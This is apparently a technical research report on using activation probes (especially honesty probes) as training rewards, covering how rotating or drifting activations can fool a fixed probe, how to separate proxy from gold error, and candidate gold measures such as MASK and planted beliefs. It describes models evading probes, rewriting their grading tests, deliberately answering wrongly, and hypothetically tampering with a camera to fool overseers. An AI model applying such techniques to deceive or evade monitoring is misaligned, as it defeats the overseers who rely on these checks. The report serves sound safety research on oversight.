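Suppose an honest answer has the activation (3, 1) and an equally likely dishonest one has (−3, 1). The probe (1, 0) scores them 3 and −3, for an average of 0. The policy term raises the average by making the honest answer more likely, but the readout term can raise it without changing the answers. If the activations rotate clockwise by an angle φ, the average score becomes sin φ, which rises as soon as the rotation begins. At 90° the activations are (1, −3) and (1, 3), and both answers score 1. The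 average reward has gone from 0 to 1, but the policy is as dishonest as before and the probe no longer separates the two answers. A new probe, (0, −1), would again score them 3 and −3.

Backpropagation through the probe uses the readout term. After the policy generates text, the update changes the weights so that the probe gives that text a higher score. Training can exploit any change in the activations that makes the probe's score wrong, including rotation and scaling. A KL penalty doesn't prevent changes that leave the output the same, because they don't increase the KL divergence. In practice, training doesn't need to find an exact rotation. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models evaded a fixed probe by shifting their activations across its decision boundary, while harmfulness remained linearly encoded.

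Ordinary policy gradient uses only the policy term, since it treats the score as a constant. It can exploit any text the probe scores incorrectly, including text the original model would almost never have written. Best-of-*n* uses neither term, because it changes no weights. It can exploit only the probe's errors on answers the original model already gives.

### Whether policy gradient puts pressure on activations

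Some researchers infer from the missing readout term that policy gradient puts no direct pressure on activations to fool the probe. For rotations, this follows in two steps. A rotation of the whole stream leaves ln π(*y*) unchanged for every answer, so ∇ln π has no component in that direction. The policy term is an average of such gradients, each multiplied by a number, so it has no component there either, whatever the reward. (This is exact for small, plain gradient steps. Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so its steps may include some rotation, but not one chosen to raise the probe's score.)

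The algorithm compares one answer with another. At any moment, each text has only one set of activations and one score, so the algorithm never compares two encodings of the same text and can't learn to prefer the one that the probe scores too highly.

With enough training, reinforcement learning could plausibly find a policy that lies undetected by changing which text it writes. The same isn't true of changes to the encoding. Without the readout term, the algorithm doesn't follow the gradient of the expected live score, so it isn't just a slower route to the same maximum. In the two-answer example, the rotation would raise the average reward from 0 to 1, but policy gradient has no tendency to make it, however long it runs.

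A better objection is that activations drift anyway. Each update changes weights that the network uses for all its answers, so making one answer more likely also changes how the network encodes others. If this drift happens to raise the probe's honesty score for certain dishonest answers, those answers get higher rewards and become more common, even though policy gradient doesn't optimize for the drift directly. An experimenter can also select for a favourable encoding by saving twenty versions of the policy and keeping the one with the highest live score. The versions have different weights, so the winner may score highest partly because of how it encodes its answers.

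The claim is right about direct pressure, but we can conclude little from it about safety. It also matters for measurement, because the plotted proxy score can rise for reasons unrelated to optimization. Policy gradient subtracts the average reward, so drift that raises all scores by the same amount has no effect on training but still raises the plotted score.

### Live readers, frozen readers and refitted probes

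Only a live reader applies the original probe to the policy's own activations. The policy already computes these activations as it writes, but using them takes some engineering. A reply in the comments on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes two options. The developer can build the probe into the software that samples the answers, or she can run the finished text through the model again, which is easier but adds significant overhead. With a live reader, a higher score may come from better answers or from drift in the policy's activations, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

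A frozen reader, such as Goodfire's, has to run every answer through an unchanged copy of the original model. This requires an extra pass and usually the memory for a second model. If training modifies only a small set of add-on weights, the developer can use one model to generate and score answers by switching those weights off for scoring. Because the copy never changes, the score is again a function *r*(*x*, *y*), so the readout term is zero and the frozen reader is in effect a reward model.

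A frozen reader cannot detect knowledge or intentions that the policy does not put into its text. Suppose the policy learns during training that a popular claim is false but repeats it anyway. The original model represents the claim as true, so a frozen reader may score the answer as honest. A live reader could in principle detect the lie.

To refit a probe, the experimenter runs her labelled texts through the current policy and fits the probe again. This takes little work if the old labels still apply, but if the policy now writes very differently, she also needs labels for its new answers. Refitting doesn't show whether the old probe had failed, so she has to compare the two. It also can't show that the information still affects the policy's output, and the new probe may have learned some other difference between the labelled texts, such as their vocabulary.

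The word "frozen" causes some confusion because papers often use it for a probe whose own weights stay fixed, even if the model it reads is changing. This report calls such a probe a live reader.

### Splitting the gap between proxy and gold

Using a live and a frozen reader together, an experimenter can separate two sources of error:

live score − gold = (live score − frozen score) + (frozen score − gold).

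The identity always holds because the frozen score cancels. The difference between the live and frozen scores measures how much the change in weights has changed the score for the same text. The difference between the frozen and gold scores measures the original readout's error on the policy's current text.

The three scores need a common scale. For an honesty probe, the scale could be the estimated fraction of honest answers. The experimenter would fit a conversion from probe scores to probabilities on labelled answers from the original model, then keep it fixed. If she refitted it during training, it would absorb some of the drift she wants to measure.

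The following numbers are invented:

| | Live | Frozen | Gold | Live − frozen | Frozen − gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| After training | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

Before training, the live and frozen readers are the same model, so their scores are equal. By the end of training, the live score exceeds the gold score by 0.37. Of this gap, 0.25 comes from text that the original probe overrates, and 0.12 comes from changes in the model's activations. Without the frozen score, a researcher would know only that the live score had risen by 0.32 while the gold score had fallen by 0.03.

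The two parts can also cancel. If the live score is 0.70, the frozen score 0.85 and the gold 0.70, the total gap is zero because drift lowers the score by the same 0.15 that the original probe overrates the text. A difference between the live and frozen scores is not always an error. In the example of the popular claim, they differ because the live score is correct. The experimenter can also measure drift on unchanged text by running the current policy over answers that the original model wrote and comparing the scores with those from before training.

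### How much activations drift without a probe reward

Some drift is a side effect of ordinary training. Researchers need to know how much drift occurs without rewarding a probe to tell whether rewarding one adds to it. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between a concept's direction before and after training, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that training barely changed the directions in a model's activations for taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. They trained two models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same prompt. In one condition the models could rewrite the tests that graded their code, and by the end they did so on 78.9% and 99.9% of test problems. To find the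 direction for each concept, Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs of sentences that differed only in that concept. They did this separately for the original models and for those trained with and without access to the tests. After training, every direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, an angle of at most about 8°.

The models' behaviour had changed drastically by then, so the stability is impressive. But the runs lasted only 200 steps and included a KL penalty, the sentences came from outside programming, and none of the models in this comparison had trained against a probe. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would be 1 even if every activation had doubled. Even a small angle can change the scores a lot. Suppose all activations share a component of 50 at right angles to the probe, and one of them has a score of 3. A rotation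 of 8.1° between the two directions (a cosine of 0.99) could change that score to 3 × 0.99 − 50 × 0.14, or about −4. Other answers' scores would drop by about the same amount, so the answers would keep their ranking but their average score would fall by about 7.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, also found little change after reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, activations on the same prompts before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. Heavier training, through instruction tuning and distillation (in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one), rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the old probes changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set.

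Geometry partly explains this. If the difference between two classes rotates by an angle θ away from a probe's direction, the probe still measures cos θ of it, which is 82% at 35°. The distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this rule predicts. As with doubling, though, a stable AUROC doesn't rule out a shift in the average score, so a probe that still ranks answers well may need a new threshold.

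The main contrary result comes from *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026), which compared a model of 0.6 billion parameters with a public version trained by GRPO. The direction separating reasoning tasks from factual questions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.453 between the two models across the layers, or about 63°. Probes fitted separately to each model still reached an AUROC of 1.00. These results are consistent with the rotation argument but are weak evidence for it. Nabi didn't train the second model, so the study can't separate the effect of GRPO from that of anything else done to the model. The refitted probes' success is also unsurprising, since a classifier given only the words of the prompts reached 0.991.

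Drift may also depend on the layer and the concept. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied fixed sparse autoencoders to a model throughout training. The set of active features gradually changed, and its overlap with the original set (features active in both, divided by features active in either) fell to 0.716. The largest change in any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output, so drift may affect a probe less in an earlier layer. However, the autoencoders left 52% of the variance in activations unexplained even at the start, so they can't show how that part changed.

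*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured the distance between average activations with and without a concept. After one model was trained on mathematics problems, the distance for refusal fell to between 0.87 and 0.92 of its original value, depending on the settings, while concepts such as stereotyping stayed comparatively stable. The changes correlated strongly with changes in behaviour. Some drift may therefore reflect a real change in the policy, and correcting for it would hide that change.

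Other studies report high similarity on a measure that can't detect rotation. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares two tables of activations, *X* and *Y*, with one row per text. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If training only rotates the activations, then *Y* = *XQ*ᵀ. Rotation doesn't affect these norms, so all three equal ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ and CKA is exactly 1. *PRISM* (2026) found values above 0.998 at every layer when it compared three models before and after reinforcement learning, and this is compatible with a fixed probe having failed completely. Low values are more informative, since rotation alone can't produce them. *RL's Razor* (2025) used a related measure, based on which texts have similar activations, and found 0.94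 after reinforcement learning but only 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning to similar accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning must therefore have changed more than the orientation of the activations.

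## What can serve as gold for an internal concept

Live, frozen and refitted readers can show how far a probe's score has drifted, but showing whether the policy has become more honest requires a gold score. "Gold" can refer to three different targets: the property in the world, such as whether an answer is true; the model's representation of that property, such as whether it internally treats the answer as true; or a labeller's judgement of whether the answer is true.

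In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) separated truth from belief by training models to believe false claims. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on them. Models trained this way usually acted on the false claim in practical tasks and defended it in debate, unless it contradicted basic science.

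Suppose that a user asks two models for the right temperature, one with the false belief and one without. A labeller who has never baked grades the answers by how confident they sound:

| The model believes | It answers | True? | Honest? | Labeller approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 °F | 450 °F, confidently | No | Yes | Yes |
| 450 °F | 350 °F, confidently, to ruin the cake | Yes | No | Yes |
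| 350 °F | 450 °F, confidently, to ruin the cake | No | No | Yes |
| 350 °F | 350 °F, with hesitation | Yes | Yes | No |

The intended target of a correctness probe is usually whether the model's assertion is true. Honesty is a relation between what a model asserts and what it represents, so even an infallible fact-checker would be the wrong gold for an honesty probe. It would fail a model that sincerely asserts a false belief, and pass one that tries to lie but says something true because it is mistaken about the facts. Few developers want to maximize the third option, a labeller's approval, for its own sake, but it is the easiest of the three to collect, and probe labels often come from it.

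A model may also not have a single, consistent belief about a claim. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It applied the law in physics problems, but when they asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false.

### Four requirements

A good gold score meets four requirements:

- It measures the intended target.
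- Its errors are independent of the proxy's errors.
- Nothing optimizes it.
- It stays valid on the text that optimization produces.

For a gold test, having errors independent of the proxy's matters more than accuracy. In an invented example, 60% of a trained policy's answers are honest, and the gold test misclassifies 10% of honest answers and 10% of dishonest ones. If its errors are independent of the proxy's, it labels 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%, of the answers honest. An experimenter who knows the error rates can recover the true share: (0.58 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1 − 0.1) = 0.6. But the dishonest answers that remain after training are those the proxy mistakes for honest ones. If the gold test makes the same mistake on 90% of them, it labels 0.54 + 0.36, or 90%, of all answers honest. A cruder test that misclassifies 30% of answers of both kinds, independently of the proxy, would label 54%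 honest, and correcting for its error rates in the same way again gives 60%.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to readouts. They argue that a method for extracting a model's knowledge from its activations can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's answers or human annotators, as long as its errors don't coincide with theirs.

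A developer can also optimize against the gold indirectly, by publishing whichever version of the policy has the highest gold score. This selection is weak, but the final result still needs a different measure. The gold's error rate is also usually measured on ordinary answers, while a heavily optimized policy may write long, evasive or strange ones, so the experimenter should check the gold by hand on answers from late in training.

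The table applies these requirements to seven candidates. Its third column assumes that the proxy is a probe fitted on labelled texts.

| Candidate | Target it measures | Errors it shares with the proxy | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier, such as a hidden test suite | The property in the world | Few, unless the same tests labelled the probe's data | Incomplete tests, or right answers for bad reasons |
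| Human or model judge of behaviour | A labeller's judgement | Many, if a similar judge labelled the probe's data | Persuasive or unfamiliar answers |
| Belief-consistency test | Whether statements match the beliefs the model gives when questioned | Few from the labels, some from role-play | Evasion, or a lie that the model maintains everywhere |
| Larger probe, or probe on a larger model | The concept as the labels define it | All errors in the labels | Both scores rise together |
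| Refitted probe | Whether the current activations still contain the information | All errors in the labels, but not those from drift | It reads information that the model doesn't use |
| Planted concept | A fact or habit that the experimenter trained into the model | Few | The planted concept differs from natural ones |
| Causal intervention | Whether what the probe reads affects the output | Some, since it often starts from the probe's own direction | It damages other information, and it doesn't score single answers |

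### Verifiers and judges

An exact verifier runs a program or compares a final answer with a known one. It doesn't read activations, so drift in them can't affect it. But it can share the probe's errors if the same tests supplied the probe's labels. For instance, a model may hard-code the outputs that the visible tests expect, producing a program that passes those tests but fails hidden ones. A probe fitted on the visible test results will learn to score such programs as correct. The visible tests wouldn't reveal this error, but hidden tests would. Even a perfect verifier can't show whether a wrong answer was a mistake or a lie.

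A judge can grade any answer but is easier to fool. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human feedback can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. If people similar to the judge labelled the probe's data, the probe will share the judge's errors. Judges do better with easier questions. In the cake experiment, another language model served as the judge and only had to decide whether an answer fitted 450 °F or 350 °F.

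Deception is harder to judge because the label depends on what the model believes and intends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks a virology question, claims that the right answer will help him build a bioweapon, and permits only a one-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt his plan. A judge with an answer key would label this as deception, even though the model had just admitted to answering wrongly on purpose.

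Reading the chain of thought helps label deception when a model writes down its intent. But these labels count all unstated deception as honest, so they can't show whether a probe detects it. A probe that only recognizes the language of scheming would score perfectly against them.

### How MASK defines honesty

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests whether a model's statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement *S* that differs from the model's belief *B* and is made with the intent that the receiver accept *S* as true. A model is inaccurate when *B* is false. By these definitions, the model that sincerely recommends 450 °F is inaccurate but honest.

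The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition whose truth the researchers know. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the proposition, for example by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood. The model also gets a neutral question about the proposition three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions. If its replies to these questions conflict, the model counts as having no belief. A judge model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values.

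Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to remove the pressure, and its replies matched the test's results in 83.6% of cases. The test doesn't measure intent. They tried to build that into the scenarios instead.

MASK is attractive as gold mainly because its honesty score compares a model's statements only with each other, so the score doesn't depend on the probe's labels or the judge's knowledge of the facts. Its main weakness is that the score is 1 minus the proportion of lies, so evasions count the same as honest statements. For example, a policy that starts with 40% honest statements, 40% lies and 20% evasions scores 60%. If training changes these to 20%, 10% and 70%, the score rises to 90% even though the proportion of honest statements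 halves. Inconsistent replies to the neutral questions also raise the score, because a model without a consistent belief can't be counted as lying. Experimenters should therefore plot the proportion of honest statements as well.

If a policy gives the same false answer under pressure and in reply to neutral questions, *S* equals *B* and the test does not detect the lie. Smith and colleagues point out that questioning may fail in this situation.

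MASK can also label a response a lie when it isn't one. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks whether certain documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would count this as a lie. Telling models to stop role-playing almost always made them drop characters like this one. But when Smith and colleagues used a plausible prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed its belief, in which case calling itself Qwen was not a lie.

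### Why a bigger probe can't certify a smaller one

The literal analogue of the 2022 reward-model experiment would use a linear probe as the proxy and a larger, non-linear probe as gold. If both learn from the same labels, there is an argument that the larger one can't certify the smaller:

1. On some texts the labels are wrong, or the concept always occurs together with something else, such as a confident tone, so that the labels can't separate the two.
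2. Fitting a probe makes it better at predicting the labels. More capacity or more data improves that prediction, which helps only where the labels match the concept.
3. Where they don't match, the two probes therefore tend to make the same errors.
4. Optimization against the small probe favours texts that it overrates, including those that the large probe also overrates.
5. On these texts both scores rise together, whatever happens to honesty.

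The weakest step is inferring that the two probes will share errors. They will both learn the same mistake when the labels are wrong. But if the labels only fail to separate several properties, one probe may learn tone, for example, and the other length, and their errors will then differ. This is a reason to use a different kind of probe, not just a larger one.

The larger probe can still measure the error that comes from the small one's limited capacity and data. The small probe's error splits into two parts:

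small − truth = (small − large) + (large − truth).

Suppose that after training, the small probe estimates that 85% of answers are honest, the large one estimates 80%, and the true figure is 50%. The experiment then reveals only 5 points of the small probe's 35-point error. If the large probe's score falls while the small one's rises, there is good evidence of overoptimization, but if both rise, overoptimization may still have occurred. An experimenter studying how a probe's size affects overoptimization can copy the full 2022 design and use the large probe to label the small one's data, but the results apply to honesty only as far as the large probe measures it.

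Extra probe capacity can also introduce errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations lack the relevant information.

More relevant training does not guarantee accurate answers either. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They trained the examined models to use a secret word internally and hint at it without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model's activations named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on models with other secret words named it in 71%. Those trained on models with the same secret word named it in only 35%, though the word was still decodable inside them.

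A probe on a larger model may give a readout closer to the property in the world, because the larger model may encode facts that the policy doesn't. But as with a frozen reader, its only input is the policy's text.

Refitting a probe on the policy's current activations does concern the policy itself. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, needed to do this after inducing emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave broadly. In one model the direction for truth had rotated by about 55°. They fitted a new probe to each trained model and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. This corrects for rotation and for shifts in the average, but the new probes still use the same labels. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how coherent a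 statement is, or how likely it is to appear in text, instead of whether the model believes it.

### What is so and what a person would believe

The problem with labels remains even if they are all correct. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To catch these, the developers train a reporter that reads the internal computation behind the AI's predictions and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can label only the situations they understand.

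Two different reporters would fit all the labels. The direct translator translates the predictor's inferences about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video. They agree wherever people judge correctly, which includes every training example, so they have the same training loss. If a convincing fake replaces the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there. Even one labelling mistake would make the human simulator fit the labels better, because it would reproduce the mistake.

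A probe for truth is ambiguous in the same way. It may read whether the model represents a statement as true, or whether the model predicts that a labeller would accept it. A larger probe may read the same thing, and judges who resemble the labellers would confirm both probes. Only cases where the labellers are wrong can distinguish the two readings, and someone has to know the truth in those cases.

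Researchers have since made progress, but mostly in settings where they already knew the answers. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. For example, in Bob's addition problems, a sum counted as correct if its first digit was one too high. The researchers fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between a probe fitted to Bob's errors (AUROC 0.53) and one fitted to the truth (0.87), for an average AUROC of about 0.79. These probes mostly followed the correct answer even though the model's output didn't. Readouts like the direct translator therefore exist, and ordinary fitting can find them. However, Bob's errors followed simple rules, while a human simulator would have to reproduce all the errors people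 make.

Another approach uses no human labels. In a 2025 test on a task that models do better than people, the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. The method failed, as its designers intended, when the "better" poem was whichever one mentioned the sun, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

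Canavan and colleagues tested such methods, along with probes fitted on easy questions, in cases where something other than the truth stands out more. In one dataset, the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a math problem. None of the techniques performed reliably across their tests, and combining several helped only partly. A human simulator might also read features like a character's agreement.

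Attempts to rule out the human simulator by changing the training objective have run into counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator needs only the video. But a reporter can use that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers then depend on the state without reporting the information it contains about the actual situation. So a readout can sometimes follow the truth beyond its labels, but researchers have no general way to confirm this on questions they can't check.

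### Planted concepts

An experimenter can avoid this problem by training a model on a fact she has chosen, so that she knows the answer in advance. Bob's errors, the secret words and the false baking temperature are all examples. She can then train the policy against a probe and compare its answers with the fact she planted. She also knows what the model believed at the start without relying on its replies or the probe's labels.

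The main doubt is whether planted concepts resemble natural ones. Slocum and colleagues found that the internal representations of implanted facts were similar to those of genuine knowledge when the facts were plausible, but distinguishable when the facts contradicted basic knowledge about the world. A probe may also detect traces of the planting. Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified the secret word almost perfectly even when the conversation was about something else. Examples from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both training and test data, so the probes may have learned to recognize the model instead of the word.

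Planting a habit of deception is harder than planting a fact. Smith and colleagues describe a model trained to give wrong answers when the user's name is Alice. The model may react to the name without representing anything about what Alice will believe. Training against the probe can also erase what the experimenter planted, so she has to test for it again at each stage of training.

### Decodability and causal use

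Information is decodable if a probe can extract it from the activations. A model uses it causally if changing it in the activations changes the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, showed that the first doesn't imply the second. They fitted a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it used, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. For a direction *u* of length 1, removal replaces *h* with

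*h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*,

which turns (3, 1) into (0, 1) if *u* is (1, 0).

In BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, a probe identified where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information left word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. A probe for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, reached 92% accuracy, but removing that information cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information.

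The same distinction applies within a single probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for a 9-billion-parameter model instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that the probe was most sensitive to and those that the model's choice between "True" and "False" was most sensitive to. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Deleting shared features reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the probe reversed 6%, and deleting random features reversed 1%.

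The features that mattered only to the probe shifted its score the most, by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. If training can change a live score through these probe-only features, the score can rise with little effect on behaviour. But the evidence covers only one model and one-word answers, and the difference was smaller on held-out statements, where the shared features reversed 12% of answers and the probe-only features reversed 8.5%.

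A model may still use information that a probe can barely decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a small vision model that counts objects. In the middle layers, where the total was harder to decode from the activations for a single object, replacing those activations with ones from another image changed the model's answer. In the last layers, probes could decode the total from these activations with over 90% accuracy, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

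A causal intervention tests the readout but doesn't show which answers are honest. In one of Tiwari and colleagues' tests, deleting the shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", without making the model more accurate. An experimenter can still repeat the intervention during training. If editing what the probe reads has less and less effect on the output while the probe's score keeps rising, the score is losing its connection to behaviour.

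### Which gold supports which claim

An experimenter needs an exact verifier to claim that a policy's answers are more often correct, preferably one that didn't label the probe's data. She needs a belief-consistency test, ideally on planted facts, to claim that the policy more often says what it believes. A higher score from a judge shows only that the judge approves more often, unless she has checked the judge against known answers. Scores from a larger probe trained on the same labels support claims about the limits of the smaller probe. A refitted probe supports the claim that information remains in the activations, and an intervention supports the claim that the model uses that information.

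Two golds of different kinds can also catch errors that a single better one would miss. If two tests each let through 20% of dishonest answers and their errors are independent, only 4% get past both, whereas a larger version of one test might let through 10%. Two tests of the same kind don't offer this benefit, since an answer that persuades one judge will probably persuade another. However, requiring an answer to pass both tests rejects more honest answers. If each test wrongly rejects 10% of them, again independently, together they reject 19%.

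Plotting the two golds separately is therefore often more useful. Sturgeon and colleagues compared emergent misalignment with training a model to adopt a historical character. When challenged, the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time, and the character-trained models did so 62% of the time. By this test, the two kinds of training look about equally deep. But on the refitted probes' false-to-true scale, the misaligned model's scores for false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, while the character-trained models' scores for beliefs of their period rose by only 0.12. The comparison is rough because the statements differed, but either measure alone would have been misleading.

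In a proxy–gold experiment, this kind of disagreement can show what went wrong. If accuracy on neutral questions stays level while lies under pressure increase, the policy has probably kept its knowledge and become less honest about it. If accuracy falls and lies don't increase, the policy has more likely acquired false beliefs or learned to repeat the same falsehood whenever anyone asks. A planted fact that the policy had no other reason to forget would help distinguish these possibilities.

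## How to read proxy and gold curves against KL divergence

An experimenter who has a gold score can plot it and the proxy score against KL divergence. How the curves look depends partly on how she computes the divergence and which units she uses for the scores.

### The horizontal axis

The usual axis is KL(π‖π₀), where π is the optimized policy and π₀ is the original. It averages over answers from the optimized policy, so it is large when that policy often writes things the original rarely wrote. The reverse, KL(π₀‖π), is large when the optimized policy has stopped writing things the original often wrote. For the best of 16 samples, the usual order gives 1.84 nats. The reverse order gives *n* − 1 − ln *n*, or 12.2 nats, because best-of-16 almost never returns the low-scoring answers that make up much of the original policy's output.

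All points on a plot also need the same π₀. Divergences from different starting policies can't be added together, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a similar example to the one here. If policies A and B use a certain phrase in 5% of their answers, policy C never uses it, and the three are otherwise identical, then KL(A‖B) is zero and KL(C‖B) is 0.05, but KL(A‖C) is infinite.

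Each prompt has its own divergence, and papers usually report the average over a set of prompts. A policy that has moved by 2 nats on every prompt has the same average as one that has moved by 40 nats on 5% of prompts and not at all on the rest. When the reward is a probe, the second case could arise if the probe is easy to fool on only one kind of question. Separate curves for different kinds of prompt would reveal this. The experimenter should measure the proxy reward, the gold reward and the divergence on the same prompts.

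Papers also differ in whether they give the divergence per token or per answer. The two are related because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

ln [π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)] = Σ ln [π(*y*ₜ|*y*₍<ₜ₎)/π₀(*y*ₜ|*y*₍<ₜ₎)],

where *y*ₜ is the *t*-th token and *y*₍<ₜ₎ the text before it. The divergence for whole answers is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 10 nats. If training makes the answers twice as long, the divergence per answer doubles to 20 nats but the figure per token stays the same. The 2022 formulas and the best-of-*n* formula both use whole answers.

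### Best-of-*n* and its upper bound

Researchers usually calculate the KL divergence of best-of-*n* rather than measure it, using the formula ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Many papers present this formula as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and the proxy prefers 1. The best of *n* samples is 1 with probability 1 − 2^−*n*, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large *n* becomes. The formula gives 1.84 nats at *n* = 16 and grows without limit.

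The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the samples. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. At *n* = 16, the error is therefore below 0.05 nats if δ is no more than about one in 10,000. Most long answers are much rarer than that, but answers such as "True" and "False" are not.

For other cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only ε, the probability that the original policy gives the selected answer:

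(1 − ε)^*n* [ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (*n* − 1)/*n*] + [1 − (1 − ε)^*n*] ln {[1 − (1 − ε)^*n*]/ε}.

When ε is tiny, this estimate is close to the usual formula. In the example with two answers, it gives the correct value of 0.69 nats at *n* = 16. The paper conjectures that the estimate's average is never below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests support the conjecture, but the paper doesn't prove it.

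The estimate assumes that no two answers have the same score, but a readout can easily give answers the same score. Suppose a probe reports only "honest" or "dishonest", and half of the original policy's long answers count as honest. Best-of-*n* then picks at random among the honest samples, so its divergence again can't exceed 0.69 nats. The estimate still gives nearly 1.84 nats at *n* = 16, because each individual answer is extremely rare. The experimenter should instead calculate the divergence over the two groups, treating each as a single outcome.

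### A second axis for representation drift

A rotation of the activations can change a live reader's score at zero KL divergence, so an experiment with a live reader needs a separate measure of drift. One candidate is the angle θ between the original probe's weights *w* and the weights *w*′ of a probe refitted to the current policy:

cos θ = *w*·*w*′/(‖*w*‖ ‖*w*′‖).

The experimenter could plot this angle below the usual curves, with one point for each saved version of the policy. If two runs reach the same live score at 8 nats, but the angle is 5° in the first and 50° in the second, drift is more likely to explain the second run's score.

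Some of the angle between the original and refitted probes is noise, since two probes fitted to the same model's activations on different labelled texts will also differ. If two such probes are 20° apart in the original model, an angle of 22° after training is no evidence of drift. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, so a refitted probe that has learned nothing will be close to 90° from the original. The angle is therefore informative only when the refitted probe has a high AUROC.

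The angle can also be large when the scores have not changed. If the first two entries of every activation are equal, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical scores even though they are 90° apart. The angle also stays at zero if all activations double or the offset shifts, although both change the score. It is best to also plot the average live score on a fixed set of answers that the original model wrote. This average is in the same units as the proxy curve and reflects both doubling and offset shifts. It may still miss drift that affects only the policy's new answers.

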